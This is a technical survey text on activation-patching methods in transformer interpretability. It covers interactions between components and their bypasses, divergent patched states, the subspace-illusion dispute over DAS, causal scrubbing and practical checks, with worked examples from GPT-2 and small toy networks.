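|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring components that work only together | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Restoring components that back each other up | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Removing components that work only together | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
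| Removing components that back each other up | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

Restoring one component at a time therefore misses those that only work together, and removing one at a time misses backups.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, treat a single component as one part and everything that bypasses it as the other. Every component of a transformer has a bypass, because the residual stream carries the output of earlier layers around it. Let Y(m, r) be the output when the component's activation comes from input m and the rest of the state comes from input r. With c for the original prompt and d for an altered one,

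effect of restoring = Y(c, d) − Y(d, d)
effect of removing = Y(c, c) − Y(d, c)
interaction = effect of removing − effect of restoring.

Most studies that rank components measure the effect of removing them, which includes the interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction equals δ_Mᵀ H δ_B. Here δ_M and δ_B are the changes in the component and its bypass from one prompt to the other, and H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the later layers' response. The interaction is zero if the later layers respond linearly over the range of these changes, and it tends to be small if the prompts are similar.

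To find out how much this matters, they ranked attention heads by both effects on five tasks, using models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings correlated at 0.996 when the altered prompt changed one word from singular to plural. For the problem of Mary, John and the drink, the correlation was 0.92 when the altered prompt swapped the names, but 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15. Most heads have little effect on any one task, so some of this disagreement may only be differences in order among heads that hardly matter.

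The rankings of important heads also change. The table shows average effects on the logit difference over 1,000 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 small, with unrelated names in the altered prompt. Each head's rank among all 144 is in brackets, and the number before the dot in its label is its layer, counting from zero.

| Head | Role | Restoring | Removing | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | copies a name to the output | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
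| 10.10 | the same, labelled a backup | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| 8.6 | steers attention away from the repeated name | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | helps to detect the repetition | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
| 10.7 | favours the wrong name | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | 0.37 |

Restoring head 9.9 helps the most, yet removing it does little harm. Restoring head 5.5 alone has almost no effect, but the intact model depends on it. The known circuit for this task has 26 heads, nine of which help to detect the repetition. All nine are in the top 26 when heads are ranked by the effect of removing them, but head 5.5 is the only one of the nine in the top 26 when they are ranked by the effect of restoring them.

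The conclusions also depend on the prompts. If the altered prompt swaps the names instead of replacing them, ranking by removal leaves head 5.5 and three similar heads out of the top 26. Both prompts then contain a repeated name, so the patch probably replaces the signal with a similar one. Effects also vary between sentences. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the restoring effect was larger than its average.

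A head's interaction value doesn't show which components it interacts with. Four of the heads labelled as backups behave much like head 9.9 and have negative interactions, as one would expect if they duplicated the main name-copying heads. But removing those main heads barely changed the effect of three of the four. Another backup, head 10.2, had an interaction of only −0.07, yet its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main heads were removed. Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing whole groups of heads, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues accept that their interaction measure can guide such searches but not replace them.

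Removing a group of components can have an effect that their individual scores would not suggest. Removing the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is intact, but once it is removed they shift the difference by 1.08 towards the wrong name. In a task about completing a range of years, removing one early feed-forward layer (the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately) reduced performance by 0.37, removing another reduced it by 0.52, and removing both reduced it by 1.11, about a quarter more than the sum.

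A set of k components has 2ᵏ − k − 1 possible interactions. For 26 heads that is about 67 million, too many to measure, but a patch with two sources has only one, which can be measured in four runs. This problem may not show up in artificial benchmarks. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested 129 small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, and in 99 of them found no interaction larger than 0.00001 for any component or input they tested.

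### A state with no natural counterpart

A patched vector may still be unusual as a whole even when its value in each subspace is ordinary. Suppose the natural states, meaning those that inputs produce, fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Combining the first number from (1, 0) with the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle.

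*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping coordinates is certain to give a natural state only if every combination of the coordinates' values occurs naturally. For two subspaces, every value of one would have to occur with every value of the other. Related concepts rarely meet this condition. In the benchmark of city attributes, for example, a perfect patch puts Paris in Japan but leaves it French-speaking and in Europe, which is true of no real city.

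To measure divergence, Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the points of one cloud to turn it into another. They compared patched states with natural ones and used the distance between two sets of natural states as a baseline. They tested three methods:

- adding Feng and Steinhardt's differences between binding labels, in Llama 3 8B
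- replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, in the same model
- swapping subspaces with Boundless DAS, in the task where Alpaca checks a price range.

All three produced more divergence than the baseline. But the distance counts every dimension, including those that later layers don't use, so a large value doesn't show that the divergence matters.

Divergence from the states a network normally produces doesn't undermine a claim about the output if it lies in directions that don't affect the output. For example, if a later layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W and the patch adds a vector v with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so later computation is unchanged. Divergence can also be harmless in directions that can affect the output. Suppose later layers use only the sign of one variable, which is usually 2 when another variable is high and 1 when it is low.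 A patch that sets the first variable to 1 while the other is high creates a new state, but the sign is still positive, so the output stays the same.

The dangerous kind of divergence activates a pathway that is silent in ordinary runs. Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how a difference in means can do this. It takes four numbers and has three hidden units, each of which outputs zero if its total is negative:

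unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5)
unit 2 = max(0, h2 − 0.5)
unit 3 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4).

The network outputs "A" if the sum of the units' activations is above zero. Each class has two natural states, and the mean A state minus the mean B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The table shows the result of adding this difference to each B state. The last row was not in the original example.

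| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two A states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both patches change the answer to "A", as intended. But the first succeeds only through unit 3, which no natural state activates, so its success doesn't show how the network normally recognises A. Averaging the two A states gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network doesn't recognise as A.

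A patch can also look safe in one context and fail in another. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, to the network, along with a number supplied by the context. When that number is 0.9, the first patched state produces "C", although none of the four natural states does. Testing only lower context values would not reveal this.

### Training patches to stay close to natural states

One remedy is to penalise divergence while searching for the subspaces. For each patch, Grant and colleagues collect natural states that already have the combination of values the patch should produce, and average them to get a target t. If h_new is the patched state, they then minimise

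L_DAS + ε · [ ½‖h_new − t‖² − ½ cos(h_new, t) ],

where L_DAS is the ordinary loss on the network's answers and ε sets the strength of the penalty. In the Alpaca task, a small ε reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

They also tested a version of the penalty that acts only on the subspaces the method has found, using an artificial dataset with ten classes, two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. Training on this penalty alone, without the loss on answers, cut divergence along the meaningful dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. The resulting subspaces also worked better on classes absent from training. Across 30 training runs with different losses, divergence accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy on new classes, though other differences between the losses could explain part of that relationship.

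Grant and colleagues point out that the penalty reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike and doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. It also needs natural examples of the desired combination, which don't exist for a French-speaking city in Japan. And because the target is an average, it can be a state that the network doesn't process normally, as in the last row of the table.

### The subspace illusion

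Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how the subspace illusion, a risk of searches such as DAS, activates a dormant pathway. Their example is a small network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

(h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x)
output = 2·h2 + h3.

Only h3 carries the signal from input to output, because h1 follows the input without affecting the output, and h2 can affect the output but is zero for every input. Suppose we patch along the direction halfway between h1 and h2, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The two runs differ by 4 in h1. The patch adds half of that difference to each of h1 and h2, which gives the state (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2·2 + 1 = 5.

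Patching along this direction gives the same output as patching h3, although h3 hasn't changed. The direction works because it combines a part that only correlates with the input and a part that only affects the output. Patching h1 alone, h2 alone or both units in full leaves the output at 1.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to find a single direction for the position of the repeated name, searching the feed-forward layer between the heads that send this signal and those that use it. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from that layer. Its 3,072 hidden numbers feed into only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the directions have no effect on the output. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. More than 100 per cent means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

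| What the patch replaces | Logit difference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| The layer's whole hidden activation | −8% | 0% |
| The direction DAS found there | 47% | 4% |
| That direction without its ignored part | 14% | 0.2% |
| A direction DAS found in the residual stream | 141% | 75% |

Copying one direction did a lot of damage, which is suspicious because copying the whole layer helped the model slightly. Most of the damage disappeared once the researchers removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the output by itself. That part must therefore have supplied a difference that activated the rest of the direction.

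### A dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They see these effects as discoveries about how networks represent information.

Wu and colleagues argue that the test for an illusion would also flag h3, the correct direction in the small network. Removing the ignored part of h3 leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching with this remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. They get 1.8 because they leave the remainder at its reduced length of 0.45. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of 5. Rescaling therefore removes their objection, although they state that it would strengthen it. The test still can't identify the illusion in this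 network, because the output depends on only one direction, and removing the ignored part from either h3 or the illusory direction leaves that direction.

The objection is stronger against the labels. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the hidden units would give the "illusory" direction the role of h3, so which direction counts as correct depends on the choice of coordinates. They answer that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as a feed-forward layer and the residual stream.

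The small network is a counterexample to Wu and colleagues' further claim that subspace patches stay within the natural states by construction. Its natural states all have the form (x, 0, x), but patching h3 gives (1, 0, 5) and the disputed patch gives (3, 2, 1), both new states with the right output. The first differs from the natural state (5, 0, 5) only in a unit that doesn't affect the output, while the second activates a unit that is zero in every natural state. As in Grant and colleagues' account, whether this does harm depends on the claim being made. Both patches show that changing the hidden layer can control the output, but if the units are real components, only the h3 patch follows the signal's normal route.

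The rest of the dispute concerns the evidence from GPT-2. Wu and colleagues regard switching 4 per cent of answers as a failure to find anything, since the model gets about 92 per cent of these sentences right and DAS often scores far higher. They add that a patch can remove a large share of the logit difference without changing behaviour. For example, lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half of the difference. This is true, but the model typically starts with odds of 33 to 1 for the right name, and removing 47 per cent of that logit difference would lower them to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually contribute to such a signal, so three effects of this size together would reliably change the answer.

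In their second experiment, they looked for directions that change which fact GPT-2 XL recalls. This experiment is easier to criticise because they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that many directions could make the model return the source's answer for one pair, and that a direction found this way would probably fail on any other fact.

Both groups found the name's position in the residual stream after the same layer, where the best direction switched 75 per cent of answers in one study and 70 per cent in the other. In the feed-forward layer, both found a rate of only about 4 per cent. Both also expect directions of the disputed kind to be common. They disagree mostly about what a successful patch should establish. A dormant pathway may be good enough for controlling a model, but the feed-forward direction fails by either group's standard as evidence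 of how the model normally works.

### Filling every component from a different source

Causal scrubbing, published by Redwood Research in 2022, tests a whole explanation at once. The experimenter states which components matter and what information each one carries. Each important component then receives its activation from a different input, chosen at random from those that match the base input on that information. Components that supposedly don't matter receive activations from arbitrary inputs. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

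In the earlier example, a network adds x, y and z, and the hypothesis is that one location holds x + y and another holds z. The base is (1, 2, 3). The first location could take its activation from (2, 1, 9), which has the same partial sum, and the second from (7, 5, 3), which has the same z. The output should stay at 6. If the first location holds only x, then y must reach the output through a component that is irrelevant under the hypothesis. That component now contains a random value, so the output will usually be wrong and the researcher can reject the hypothesis.

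Causal scrubbing can therefore reject an explanation that leaves out information the network needs, but not one that includes too much. Suppose the hypothesis is that the first location stores x and y separately. The sources for that location would have to match the base on both numbers, so they would also match on the sum, and the test would succeed even if the network stored only the sum. A hypothesis that every detail of the input matters always passes, because it only allows activations to be replaced with identical ones. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out if the researcher looks only at average performance.

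Grant and colleagues list causal scrubbing among the methods that deliberately create divergent states. When the activations of dozens of components come from unrelated inputs, performance may fall because the explanation being tested is wrong or because later layers can't handle the mixture.

### Checks for a multi-source patch

These results justify several checks on a patch that takes two concepts from two sources:

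1. **Run all four versions.** Compare the unpatched run, each replacement alone, and both together. Measure the effects in logits as well as accuracy, because a small shift may not change any answers. If the joint effect isn't close to the sum, neither replacement alone is a reliable guide to the pair.
2. **Reverse the direction and vary the prompts.** Restore the concepts in an altered run as well as removing them from an intact one, and use more than one kind of altered prompt. Search groups of components too. Wu and colleagues found no direction for the name's position in any single attention head of the relevant layer, although one in the heads' combined output switched 48 per cent of answers.
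3. **Compare the patched state with natural ones.** If some input has the intended combination of concepts, its activation shows what the patch should have built. Besides the distance between them, compare which later units are active, since that is how unit 3 would give itself away.
4. **Test the divergence itself.** Grant and colleagues suggest finding the natural states nearest to the patched one, isolating the part of the patched state that they can't account for, and adding that part to other natural states. If the outputs change, the divergence may be harmful. They warn that this is only approximate and can miss effects that appear in other contexts.
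5. **Patch more and less than the subspace.** A direction that works when the whole component doesn't is a warning sign. So is an effect that mostly disappears without the part that later layers ignore, or a remaining part that hardly varies between natural inputs.
6. **Test on new inputs and in new contexts.** Besides catching memorised training pairs, this may expose a change that the original prompts kept hidden.
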